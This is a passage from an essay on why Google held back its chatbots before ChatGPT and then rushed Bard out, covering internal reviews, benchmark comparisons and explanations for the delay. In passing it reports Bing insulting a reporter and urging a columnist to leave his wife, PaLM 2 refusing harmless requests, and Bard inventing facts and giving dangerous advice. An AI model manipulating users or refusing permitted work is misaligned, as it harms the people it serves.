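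Training did not reduce Sparrow's violations of the rules against stereotypes, insults, medical advice and legal advice, which would have worried a reviewer. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was because Sparrow often found web pages that supported a bad answer, and because they had collected less data on distressing subjects to protect their raters. They wrote that the rules needed to be substantially expanded and refined before real-world use.

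DeepMind compared Sparrow only with its own models, so the results don't show how it compared with ChatGPT. Sparrow's training method was broadly the same as OpenAI's, and it had a search tool that ChatGPT lacked. However, DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public, and did not test it on writing letters, summarising documents or fixing code, the sort of work that made ChatGPT useful for more than looking things up.

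### Bard in the spring of 2023

Bard gave outsiders their first chance to try a general chatbot running on LaMDA. Google opened access on 21 March 2023, using what it called a lightweight version of the model, which needed much less computing power and could therefore serve more people. Google has not published the size of this version. Bard did not yet officially support programming.

Early reviews of Bard were poor. James Vincent and colleagues at The Verge tried everyday requests on Bard, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing that week and were surprised by how limited Bard was beside the other two. In April, a group of American neurosurgeons reported that ChatGPT correctly answered 62.4% of 149 practice questions for their specialty's oral examination, while OpenAI's newer GPT-4 answered 82.6% and Bard 44.2%.

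On a New York Times podcast at the end of March, Pichai compared Bard to a souped-up Honda Civic racing more powerful cars, and said Google would soon move Bard to its more capable PaLM models. By 10 May Bard was running on PaLM 2, a newer PaLM model. A comparison from April may therefore have tested either a LaMDA or a PaLM model, depending on the day.

The best-known blind ranking began that May. In Chatbot Arena, run by researchers mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, a user types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before learning their names. The organisers convert the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

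P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In the 25 May ranking, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT, was rated 1143. Google's chat version of PaLM 2 was rated 1042, just below Vicuna, an open chatbot with only 13 billion parameters. By the formula, the OpenAI model would win about 64% of its contests with Google's, leaving ties aside. PaLM 2 lost some contests because it refused requests that look harmless. The Arena used the version Google sold to programmers, so Bard might have done better or worse.

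These results provide little direct evidence about the full LaMDA of 2022. Bard ran on a smaller model, and small models did particularly badly in the earlier tests. On GSM8K, the LaMDA with 68 billion parameters solved 8.2% of the problems when it wrote out its steps, and the one with 8 billion solved 1.6%. The full LaMDA would presumably have beaten the lightweight Bard. But Google had almost four months after ChatGPT's launch to improve Bard's training, time that a LaMDA chatbot released in 2022 would not have had. The Arena ranking is no evidence about LaMDA, since Google had already replaced LaMDA by then.

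Still, the spring results count against Google having had a product equal to ChatGPT ready to release. Google had strong reason to show its best work in March 2023, when Microsoft was advertising a new Bing, but what it could offer the public at an affordable cost was visibly weaker.

### The insiders' claims, system by system

Several people who worked on Google's chatbots have since described them as ChatGPT's equals. They may be right about how the chatbots felt to talk to, which neither mathematics problems nor the labels in the LaMDA paper capture well. But none of these people has published scores, and anyone who remembers a chatbot from 2021 as astonishing was comparing it with what else existed then.

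Mustafa Suleyman's description of LaMDA as ChatGPT before ChatGPT holds for open conversation, where LaMDA was probably close to ChatGPT and may have been more entertaining. For general assistance, it was clearly behind. Its base model was much weaker at problems that take several steps, Google had not trained it on the kinds of requests people brought to ChatGPT, and its own builders published faulty code as an example of what it could do. FLAN shows that Google could have narrowed the gap in following instructions within weeks, using little compute. That training probably would not have fixed the weakness in reasoning, since no published result suggests that it would.

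With PaLM and instruction tuning, Google's underlying technology was level with OpenAI's or ahead. PaLM scored 56.9% on GSM8K against 63.1% for OpenAI's Codex, and did slightly better than Codex on StrategyQA. In October 2022 Google researchers published Flan-PaLM, which applied FLAN's method to PaLM with far more tasks. It scored 75.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists that figure as the best previous result and gives GPT-3.5 70.0%, though Google's score came from a majority vote over many answers, which raised it slightly. By the month before ChatGPT, then, Google had a model that was probably capable enough. But it had not published an assistant made by training that model on people's real requests, and a model with 540 billion parameters would have been expensive to run for millions of users. The Arena result for PaLM 2 suggests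 that the assistant training was not a trivial step, since Google was still behind on it half a year later.

DeepMind's Sparrow was the closest of the three to ChatGPT in method. A limited release as a question-answering tool, with warnings about medical and legal questions, would have been technically feasible in late 2022. Whether Sparrow could have done the other things ChatGPT did is unknown. Even less is known about LMChat, the DeepMind chatbot that Thibault Sottiaux describes as ChatGPT a year early, because nobody has published a test or transcript of it. Jeff Dean's memories do not strengthen Sottiaux's claim, because in the remarks Singh quotes, Dean does not say that Google's internal chatbot could do what ChatGPT did.

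## December 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT's effect on Google and the release of Bard

By late 2022 Google had stronger models than LaMDA but no finished assistant to match ChatGPT. On 21 March 2023, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google began letting the public use Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Google told the Journal that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, but it had been doing that work while executives were refusing to release the chatbot. The main change in those sixteen weeks was that executives became willing to accept more risk.

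### The code red

Google's management declared a "code red" within about three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times. An internal memo and audio recording showed that Pichai was holding a series of meetings on AI strategy and had upended the work of numerous groups. Google moved teams from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse of its products) and elsewhere to help develop and release AI products before its May conference. The transfers may have strengthened safety work on the new products, or they may have shifted safety staff to launch work.

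According to a later Times report, excerpted on Slashdot, Pichai declared the code red himself. He said he was not the one who used the phrase, though Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny the code red happened.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had stepped back from running the company in 2019. *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight* (Edwards, 2023) says the Times reported in January 2023 that they had held several emergency meetings with executives about ChatGPT. A slide presentation seen by the Times listed more than 20 products for 2023, along with a version of the search engine with chatbot features. Firstpost's *ChatGPT has forced Google to rethink its AI strategy* says Google wanted the search demonstration to prioritize accurate facts, safety and the removal of misinformation. Google had raised the same concerns about its earlier chatbots,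 but it now also had a timetable for its products.

### Faster reviews and a lower bar

Google also looked for ways to speed up its reviews. After ChatGPT's release, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, met the Advanced Technology Review Council, the executives who had ruled in 2021 that no large language model could launch without a full review. The best account is Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 Times article. It draws on a recording of Jen Gennai, who led Responsible Innovation, describing the meeting to her staff. Walker said that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and told the council to fast-track such projects. Gennai summed up his message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

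In December 2022 Gennai called her own group together. Google scored each product in several categories to measure whether it was ready for release. According to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, she said that a product still had to score 100% on child safety but did not have to reach 99% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. For fairness, she said, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", and that could be enough for a launch.

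Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores. If they were the share of test cases that a product passed, a bar of 99% would allow one failure in every hundred cases, and 80 or 85% would allow 15 to 20. Gennai was giving advice in a meeting, though, and it is unclear whether Google had ever held a product to 99%. Her remark does show that the head of the review group expected to trade some fairness for speed. Fairness was one of the two reasons executives had reportedly given for refusing Meena.

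Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". One former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers could have trouble getting access to its most advanced models, so they often tried ideas on other companies' models first.

### The announcement and the telescope

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, said that using a lightweight version of LaMDA would let Google collect more feedback. At first, only "trusted testers" could use Bard. Asked about the timing, Google told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

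Pichai suggested using Bard to explain the discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old. In a short promotional video on Twitter, Bard answered a similar question by claiming that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004. The Webb telescope took its own first picture of such a planet in 2022, and news of this may have been the source of Bard's error.

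Reuters found the error on 8 February, shortly before Google presented Bard at an event in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value (Coulter and Bensinger, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*). The Paris event also disappointed investors, because Google gave no details of when or how Bard would come to its search engine, and Microsoft had already opened a version of the new Bing the day before. News stories have nonetheless often attributed the whole fall to Bard's mistake about a telescope. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Reuters, thought that Google had "fallen asleep" on using AI in search and had then rushed. Some investors probably sold their shares because they thought Google was late, and others because they thought it had been careless.

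A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week. Google had chosen the example itself, and one search would have exposed the mistake. The executives who had feared public demonstrations for years were right that one could embarrass the company.

### Bing

Microsoft had also hurried, launching the new Bing in a limited preview on 7 February. Microsoft's ethicists and other employees had warned ten months before Bard's release that the technology behind the company's planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. Within days of the launch, users reported that the chatbot had insulted them. It told Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, that he was ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin (GBH 2023). In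 a two-hour conversation with the Times columnist Kevin Roose, it declared its love for him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, Microsoft reported that 71% of its testers, who came from more than 169 countries, had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. It traced the strange replies to conversations of 15 or more questions, in which the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes took on the user's tone. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns, each consisting of a question and an answer, and each user to 50 turns a day. It said that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. After complaints, it raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, and it planned to raise the daily limit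 to 100, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

Microsoft argued that it could not have improved such a product "solely in the lab". Microsoft (2023) repeated the argument in May as it widened access, calling the preview critical to its success. The public quickly found that long conversations confused Bing, and the remedy was simple, but testers in a laboratory could have found the fault too. Google's testers had talked to Meena for up to 28 turns and to LaMDA for up to 30, so conversations long enough to confuse Bing were ordinary practice in the field.

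Five weeks before Bard opened, the episode gave Google fresh evidence that a fluent chatbot could behave alarmingly. Google still launched Bard, but it capped the length of conversations, much as Microsoft had done with Bing.

### What Google's reviewers wanted

A week after the Paris event, Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours testing Bard. Bloomberg reported some of their comments. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". An employee who asked how to land a plane regularly got advice that would have led to a crash. Another got answers about scuba diving that "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February, an employee posted a message in an internal group saying "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed.

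Unhappy employees chose which complaints to pass on, so these complaints don't show how often Bard failed. Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had checked Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots.

In March 2023, two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release because they thought it was not ready, despite its safeguards. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai disputed that she had played down the risks, saying she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She also said that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that she had then passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, and that they had approved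 a limited experimental launch with more guardrails and disclaimers.

Both versions can be true, since a document can list more risks while describing each of them more mildly. Gennai's explanation also comes close to confirming that the reviewers' recommendation was removed. If it was, the leaders who made the decision may never have read that two of the company's own reviewers wanted to stop the launch. Calling Bard an experiment lowered the public's expectations and, by Gennai's account, also took away the reviewers' say over whether to release it.

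Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI Principles. Google had cut at least three people from the responsible AI team in its January layoffs, including the head of governance and programmes. Current and former staff told Bloomberg that Google had instructed safety staff not to get in the way of the new products. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for Google Cloud products and sensitive subjects such as biometrics, but Google wrote in its report for 2023 that it reviewed all generative AI projects. Google may have changed the rule after Bloomberg's article appeared in April, or the two sides may have meant different things by "review".

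### The opening

On 21 March, Google opened a waiting list for Bard in the United States and Britain. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called Bard an experiment and admitted that it could state falsehoods confidently. They included an example in which it got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. After Bard's mistake about the telescope, Google had evidently decided to disclose such errors itself. Bard often offered several drafts of an answer, and a "Google it" button led to a search where users could check it.

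These precautions resembled the limited release that Meena's team had asked for in 2020. Within two months, Google replaced the model with PaLM 2, which Google's *What's ahead for Bard* describes as "far more capable". The company had released the weaker model first and improved the product in public, which it had declined to do with Meena or LaMDA.

### Publishing less

For years Google had published its research but kept its chatbots in-house. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, whose researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, told his staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that he said at the research division's quarterly meeting that this was because OpenAI had kept up with Google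 by reading its papers.

Google had restricted papers before, but mostly ones that criticised its technology. The Times reported that in January 2022 Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a mathematical argument that the largest models are more open to attack and pose unusual privacy risks. He published it through his university, the École Polytechnique, and resigned in 2023. Dean's instruction also covered useful research and was meant to protect a commercial lead.

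The LaMDA paper had given the model's size, the mix of its training text, its electricity use and the share of its replies that were unsafe. Google's technical report on PaLM 2, published in May 2023, did not even disclose the number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had disclosed just as little in March. Outsiders could now try a chatbot, but they were told less about the technology. Only a paper by Google's researchers had let them know in 2020 that the company was holding back a capable chatbot. Under the new policy, a company could hold back such a model without outsiders knowing of the delay.

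### What harm followed

Alphabet's shares had recovered their February loss by early April. Bard produced nothing on the scale of Tay's racist tweets or Bing's threats, and no public report has connected an injury to its advice on flying or diving. The lack of reported injuries is only partly reassuring, since few people ask a chatbot how to land a plane during a flight.

Some of Bard's failures were real but limited. Fortune reported on its *Google AI* page in April 2023 that a research group had found that, with the right prompts, Bard would generate misinformation on eight out of ten topics. This finding shows how easily people could misuse Bard, but not how often they did. In June the Irish data protection regulator delayed Bard's launch in the European Union until Google supplied more information about privacy. In September users discovered that Google Search was listing Bard conversations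 that people had shared by link. Google called this an error and corrected it.

The clearest harm came from invented facts. In November 2023 a group of Australian academics apologised for accusing large consulting firms, in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, of scandals that never happened. One of them had taken the accusations from Bard. A month later Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, told a New York court he had found three legal precedents with Bard and sent them to his own lawyer, who cited them in a filing. None of the cases existed. Cohen said he had taken Bard for a kind of "super-charged search engine". By then Bard was running on PaLM 2, a better model, but it still invented facts.

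The executives had therefore been right that a chatbot from Google would mislead people who trusted it as they trusted its search results. But the damage was modest enough to suggest that a small, labelled release in 2021 or 2022 would have been tolerable. Bard is an imperfect test of that, because many users had already learned from ChatGPT to expect mistakes, and the slower harms that Gennai's team had listed, such as emotional attachment to chatbots, were unlikely to come to light within a year.

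ChatGPT did not ruin Google's business, though some inside the company had feared it would. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red of his own in December 2025 over Gemini, the successor to Bard. Google might have caught up without overriding its reviewers in March 2023, but it might also have caught up because it hurried.

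## Competing explanations of Google's restraint

Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, a model that Google had kept from the public since 2021, so a large improvement in the model cannot explain why executives refused to release LaMDA and then accepted Bard. The reversal helps test the reasons people have given for the delay, because only some of them can explain a change of mind within sixteen weeks.

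The reversal alone does not show whether Google had held back out of caution or because its chatbots were not capable enough. The answer depends on what Google would have done with a better LaMDA. Executives who objected only to its mistakes would have released a chatbot that made few, while those who feared for search advertising would have found a better one more threatening.

Nearly all the testimony about why Google withheld the chatbots comes from people who made the decision, left because of it or later competed with Google. Most of it also dates from after ChatGPT's success had made the refusals to release them look bad.

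### Safety and fairness standards

Google named safety and bias as its reasons for withholding a Meena demo in January 2020, when it had no failure to excuse. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president in charge of search, gave similar reasons in October 2023, when he testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search engine. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports his testimony that a release had been "not quite yet responsible" because of concerns about factuality and toxicity. He was defending Google, and a more selfish motive would have helped the government's case. But his account is close enough to the 2020 announcement that he is unlikely to have invented it for the trial.

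Google's standard for releasing a chatbot changed, so waiting for one to meet a fixed standard does not explain the delay. Jen Gennai told her reviewers that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough, instead of 99%. LaMDA's published safety score was 95.2%. If the two scores are comparable, which nobody outside Google can check, LaMDA would have failed at 99% and passed at 85%.

A sincere reviewer could have changed her mind without lowering her standards. The harm a release adds depends on what the public already has, and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a Google chatbot was no longer the first of its kind. But Google did not give this reason for releasing Bard. It told the Wall Street Journal that there was a lot of excitement about chatbots, and two of its reviewers still wanted to stop the launch.

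If Google's standard was sincere, a better model would have shortened the delay, and Google could have made one fairly cheaply by collecting safety labels earlier. But some of the worry was too broad for any improvement to settle, because a more capable chatbot would have carried at least as many risks. James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president for technology and society, told a conference in December 2022 that the technology carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges", as Curry reported in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (2022).

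### Damage to Google's reputation

At a staff meeting in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's launch, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had long had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who answered alongside Pichai, said that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. Gizmodo reported that Dean and Pichai thought releasing such models too quickly could damage Google's brand. Both accounts rely on a CNBC report.

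The explanation Pichai and Dean gave their colleagues is the best single piece of evidence about Google's motive. They had as much authority over the decision as anyone, and they were speaking within weeks of ChatGPT's launch to people who knew LaMDA. They were also defending themselves, but Dean talked about protecting Google, whereas a company that wanted to sound high-minded would have talked about protecting the public.

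Concern for users and concern for reputation usually lead a company to the same decision. They lead to different decisions when each mistake does little harm but the audience is huge. Suppose a chatbot gives an embarrassing reply in one conversation in a million. A startup with 10,000 conversations a day would see one about every hundred days. A Google product with ten million a day would produce ten daily, any of which could make the news. Making the chatbot ten times better would still leave one a day. Fear for its reputation would therefore have led Google to hold back a better model too, though perhaps for less time. That fear also fits the way Google showed LaMDA to the public, through recordings it had chosen and an app that limited conversation to dogs.

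TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) summarises an interview about Mallaby's 2026 biography of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Mallaby said that Google had working prototypes in 2022 but feared that their hallucinations would damage its reputation as a reliable source. He also said Hassabis had admitted to him that people turned out to be far more tolerant of such tools than Google had assumed. The admission comes by way of a biographer and a digest, and excessive caution is an easy fault to confess. Still, it explains Google's reversal well. After ChatGPT's release, executives could see that the public would forgive errors, and being late had also become embarrassing.

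Hassabis sounded less relaxed at the time. In March 2023 he said that developers should use the scientific method to understand a system before deciding when and how to release it, according to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). Jay reports that in the biography he also says OpenAI had made no fundamental breakthrough, and that Altman had simply been bold enough to release a language model with no thought for safety. Hassabis competes with Altman, and the two remarks are hard to reconcile, because if people coped with the errors, releasing ChatGPT was less reckless than he suggests.

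### Protection of search advertising

In 2023 the US Justice Department argued in court that Google had been well ahead in generative AI and had held the technology back for fear of losing its monopoly in search. The department needed to show harm to consumers, and deliberately delaying a technology would count as harm. A similar argument had helped the government break up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s. Alba and Nylen report that the lawyers cited as evidence how quickly Google produced its own AI tools once Microsoft entered the race. Before the trial, the department's lead lawyer, Kenneth Dintzer, had been more cautious, telling Judge Amit Mehta that nobody could know whether chatbots would have come sooner without Google's monopoly (PYMNTS).

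Testifying for Google, Elizabeth Reid, a vice-president of search, denied that the company had rushed Bard out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023). Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* accused Google of rewriting history, and her denial is hard to accept after the code red. Judge Mehta found in 2024 that Google had accelerated Bard's public trial, and he called generative AI perhaps the clearest example of competition improving search. So a rival did change the timing, but his ruling against Google rested on the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, not on any suppression of chatbots.

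Several insiders support the theory, including Mustafa Suleyman, Thibault Sottiaux and the Journal's sources, though Suleyman and Sottiaux now work for Google's rivals. Executives also worried that website owners would lose visitors if a chatbot summarized their pages. According to Fox Business, they said that any generative answers in search must not upset those owners.

If Google had only been protecting its advertising, it would have released chatbots that did not answer questions, but it withheld those too. Meena's builders had suggested using it for language practice and game characters, which would have taken almost no revenue from Google's search engine. Laboratories without advertising to protect, such as Anthropic, were cautious too. According to *Book review*, a post about Mallaby's biography on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic had already built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT but had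 not released it, and OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to do so.

It is also unclear how much Google's executives expected to lose. Mehta (2025) observed in *United States v. Google LLC* that no witness at the 2023 trial described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. A company accused of monopoly usually gains by pointing to new rivals, so this silence suggests that Google's witnesses did not see much of a threat. But they also had a reason to keep quiet, because admitting fear of chatbots would have supported the government's theory.

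Mehta found that by 2025 chatbots had not taken commercial searches, such as those for products to buy, away from Google. Google's American searches had risen by 1.5 to 2% since it put AI-written summaries at the top of its results. Apple's Safari browser seemed to be an exception, as an Apple executive testified that Google searches there had fallen for the first time in 22 years. The fear has therefore been mostly wrong so far, but executives could not have known that in 2021.

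This motive passes both tests. A better LaMDA would have been a greater threat to search, and once ChatGPT existed, withholding LaMDA no longer protected it. So the motive could have produced Google's behaviour, but there is little direct evidence that it did. Neither the Journal's article nor the trial coverage quotes a document in which an executive refuses to release a chatbot in order to protect advertising.

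### Wrong answers from a search company

Dean's podcast remarks about Google's early chatbots circulated again in August 2026, when he left the company to found an AI startup, Discovery Loop. Newspapers presented them as a revelation, but according to Mint he had recorded them before announcing his departure, so he was speaking as a Google executive. He said that search demanded high accuracy and that the models "were not near that bar". Mint adds that Google feared losing search traffic, but Dean does not mention this in the words it quotes.

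Reid said under oath that the technology was new and made mistakes. "That's why we've been hesitant to put it forward," she testified, according to Verdict. Sergey Brin told a Stanford audience in December 2025 that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025)). In September 2024 he had called the company "too timid to deploy" language models, as Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'* reports. Brin had stepped back from running Google in 2019, so his remarks are weak evidence about particular refusals to release chatbots. At Stanford he also admitted making the opposite mistake with Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, which he had brought out before it was polished or cheap enough.

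LaMDA did make errors, but how much they mattered depended on what it was compared with. Jay argues that Google's test was whether a chatbot was better than Google Search. ChatGPT would have failed that test too, since the closely related InstructGPT still hallucinated often. So even if LaMDA had been as good as ChatGPT, Google would not have released it as long as executives compared it with search. No model that existed in 2022 could have met that standard, so this explanation combines a technical limit with Google's choice of standard.

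Google's chatbots were still making errors when the company decided to release one. In April 2023 Bard answered a question about inflation with titles and summaries of economics books that did not exist. Pichai acknowledged the same month that such inventions were still common (Fortune, 2023). In July Debbie Weinstein, who ran Google's British business, said that people could not trust Bard for accurate information (Prakash, 2023).

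Google had changed what it compared its chatbot with. At a staff meeting on 2 March 2023, Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product, responded to worried employees by presenting Bard as a companion rather than as search (Mollman 2023). Google could have described Meena that way in 2020. By early 2023 Google also had an in-house name, NORA ("no one right answer"), for the kind of question where Reid thought generative AI would be most useful.

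In March 2023 a Google spokesman told the Journal about the gap between a prototype and a reliable product. That was a fair point about Google Assistant, which users expected to work, but it does not explain why Google refused a labelled demo. Later that month Google opened what amounted to a prototype and called it an experiment.

### Uses beyond search

Dean's admission that Google underestimated how useful chatbots could be is believable, because executives rarely invent confessions that make them look less perceptive. It also fits his remark at the December 2022 meeting, reported by 9to5Google, that talking to a chatbot "really strikes a need that people seem to have". He had known about Google's own chatbots for almost three years by then, but the need became plain only after millions of people had used a rival's. This underestimate explains the reversal very well, because ChatGPT gave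 Google's executives the information they had lacked.

At Stanford, Brin described a related failure. He said Google had not taken the transformer seriously enough after publishing it in 2017 and had not invested in the computing power to scale it up. This explanation fits the years when De Freitas built Meena with part-time volunteers. It fits LaMDA less well, because training it took about as much computation as training GPT-3. By 2021 Google was paying to build large chatbots but was not finding out how people would use them.

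De Freitas and Shazeer had told colleagues how much chatbots would change, so executives had probably heard a version of the argument. Shazeer has said little in public about the refusals, and he had a startup to promote when he spoke. But even the enthusiasts talked mostly about conversation and search. Mehta's 2025 opinion lists writing text, producing code and creating images as things that chatbots do and traditional search engines do not. Those uses received little attention in the refused requests or in AI Test Kitchen. OpenAI had not foreseen ChatGPT's popularity either, but its customers had been sending it requests for years.

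With a better model, Google would have noticed some of the uses it missed. People who recall its early chatbots describe them as pleasant to talk to at lunch, and none recall colleagues using them to write memos. If LaMDA had been good at writing memos, thousands of employees would probably have discovered this in 2022 without help from the public.

### The cost of each answer

Every reply from a language model uses computing time, and public estimates of the cost vary widely. Altman wrote in December 2022 that the average chat cost OpenAI "single-digits cents". In February 2023 John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that a search cost about a fifth of a cent, so by Hennessy's ratio an exchange would cost about 2 cents. The research firm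 SemiAnalysis estimated ChatGPT's cost at 0.36 cents per query.

Revenue per search is also uncertain, because outsiders disagree about how many searches Google handles. Google earned about $162 billion from search in 2022. Morgan Stanley estimated 3.3 trillion searches, or 4.9 cents each, while SemiAnalysis assumed about 10 trillion, or 1.6 cents each. Depending on the estimates used, a chatbot's answer cost from 7% to more than 100% of the revenue from an average search.

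Cost is a good reason not to put a chatbot behind every search. Morgan Stanley projected $6 billion of extra costs by 2024 if AI answered half of Google's queries in 50 words each, and Alphabet's profit in 2022 was just under $60 billion. Cost is also a good reason to hesitate over Assistant. If each of its 500 million monthly users had asked one question a day, at 2 cents an answer, the total would have been about $3.7 billion a year. LaMDA would probably have cost more than these estimates, because it wrote 16 candidate replies for each one it sent.

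But cost is no reason to refuse a small demo. At the same price, 100,000 people each asking ten questions a day would have cost about $7 million a year. Google could also pay more easily than a startup, since it had been designing its own AI chips for years and owned data centres on a scale that, as Brin noted, few companies can match.

No one who has described the refusals mentions cost. Google's reversal also counts against cost as the explanation, because answers did not become dramatically cheaper in sixteen weeks. Google instead used a lightweight LaMDA for Bard, and it had already trained small versions by January 2022. Cost probably influenced which model the public got and how quickly Google admitted people from the waiting list. A better model would most likely have been bigger and more expensive, making a mass release harder.

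### Divided authority

By 2022 Google Brain, DeepMind and the Assistant team were all working on chatbots. According to Reid, Search had been running internal demonstrations of generative answers since early that year. None of the four could launch a chatbot without a review by the Advanced Technology Review Council.

The division between Brain and DeepMind hindered Google more in building a good assistant than in releasing one. In autumn 2022 Google had a strong base model, PaLM, and DeepMind had experience training a chatbot on human preferences, but nobody had combined the two. Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 under Hassabis, although they were eight time zones apart and many people expected the merger to fail.

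Mallaby credits its success to the "strike team", a method that Hassabis had brought from video game development. Researchers normally pursue their own ideas, but managers can suspend that work and move everyone onto one shared body of code with a defined goal. DeepMind had used this method to build AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Brain had nothing equivalent. Within two and a half years of the merger, Google's Gemini models were outranking OpenAI's on benchmarks, according to TBPN Digest. Mallaby had unusual access to Hassabis, so his account may flatter Hassabis.

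Divided authority is a poor explanation for the refusals themselves, because Pichai had authority over all four groups. He had presented LaMDA himself, but he did not promise to release it even when its two leading researchers were about to leave. When he did want a chatbot released, Google released one in sixteen weeks, a month before the merger. A better model would still have had to get past the same committees, though one instruction from Pichai would have shortened the process.

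### Ranking the causes

The table ranks the seven causes by how much each contributed to the delay between 2020 and early 2023.

| Cause | Would it have delayed a better model? | Can it account for the reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Damage to reputation | Yes, though for less time | Yes, because the public forgave ChatGPT's errors and lateness became embarrassing |
| 2. Uses beyond search not seen | Partly, since a better model would have made them obvious | Yes, because ChatGPT revealed them |
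| 3. Wrong answers | Yes, while executives judged chatbots by search | Only through a change of comparison |
| 4. Protection of search advertising | Yes, and more strongly | Yes, because withholding no longer protected anything |
| 5. Safety and fairness standards | Less, if the standards were fixed | Only if Google lowered them or counted the harm differently |
| 6. Divided authority | A little | Yes, because Pichai intervened |
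| 7. Cost of each answer | Only for a mass product | No |

Damage to reputation ranks first among the explanations because Pichai and Dean named it at the time. It overlaps with concern about wrong answers, since a false statement under Google's name was the embarrassment that search executives could most easily imagine. Combined, the two would rank first by a wider margin.

The order in the middle of the table is less certain. Safety and fairness would rank higher for 2020 alone, since they are the only reasons Google published for withholding Meena. They rank fifth over the whole period because executives relaxed the standards as soon as they put Google at a competitive disadvantage. Search advertising would belong near the top if the council's records showed that its members weighed lost advertising revenue when they ruled on language models in 2021.

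How much of the delay was due to caution also depends on which chatbot Google might have released. Google could have released a labelled chatbot for casual conversation by 2021, and perhaps in 2020 with safety labels that it had not yet collected. Caution explains most of the delay in releasing that chatbot. In 2022 Google had no general assistant as good as ChatGPT to withhold, so caution affected that product mainly indirectly, by leaving Google without requests from outside users to train on.

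## Why established firms wait and newcomers release

In 2022 OpenAI had no search engine and was not a household name, so it had little reason to share Google executives' fears for their advertising and brand. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether a firm with a profitable business gains less than a newcomer from releasing something new. Their models leave out much of the chatbot story, but they help show which facts matter.

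### The replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether an invention is worth more under monopoly or under competition. He imagined a new process that lowers a product's unit cost. In the competitive case, firms sell at cost and pay an inventor a royalty to use the process. In the monopoly case, nobody else can enter the market, so only the monopolist can invent.

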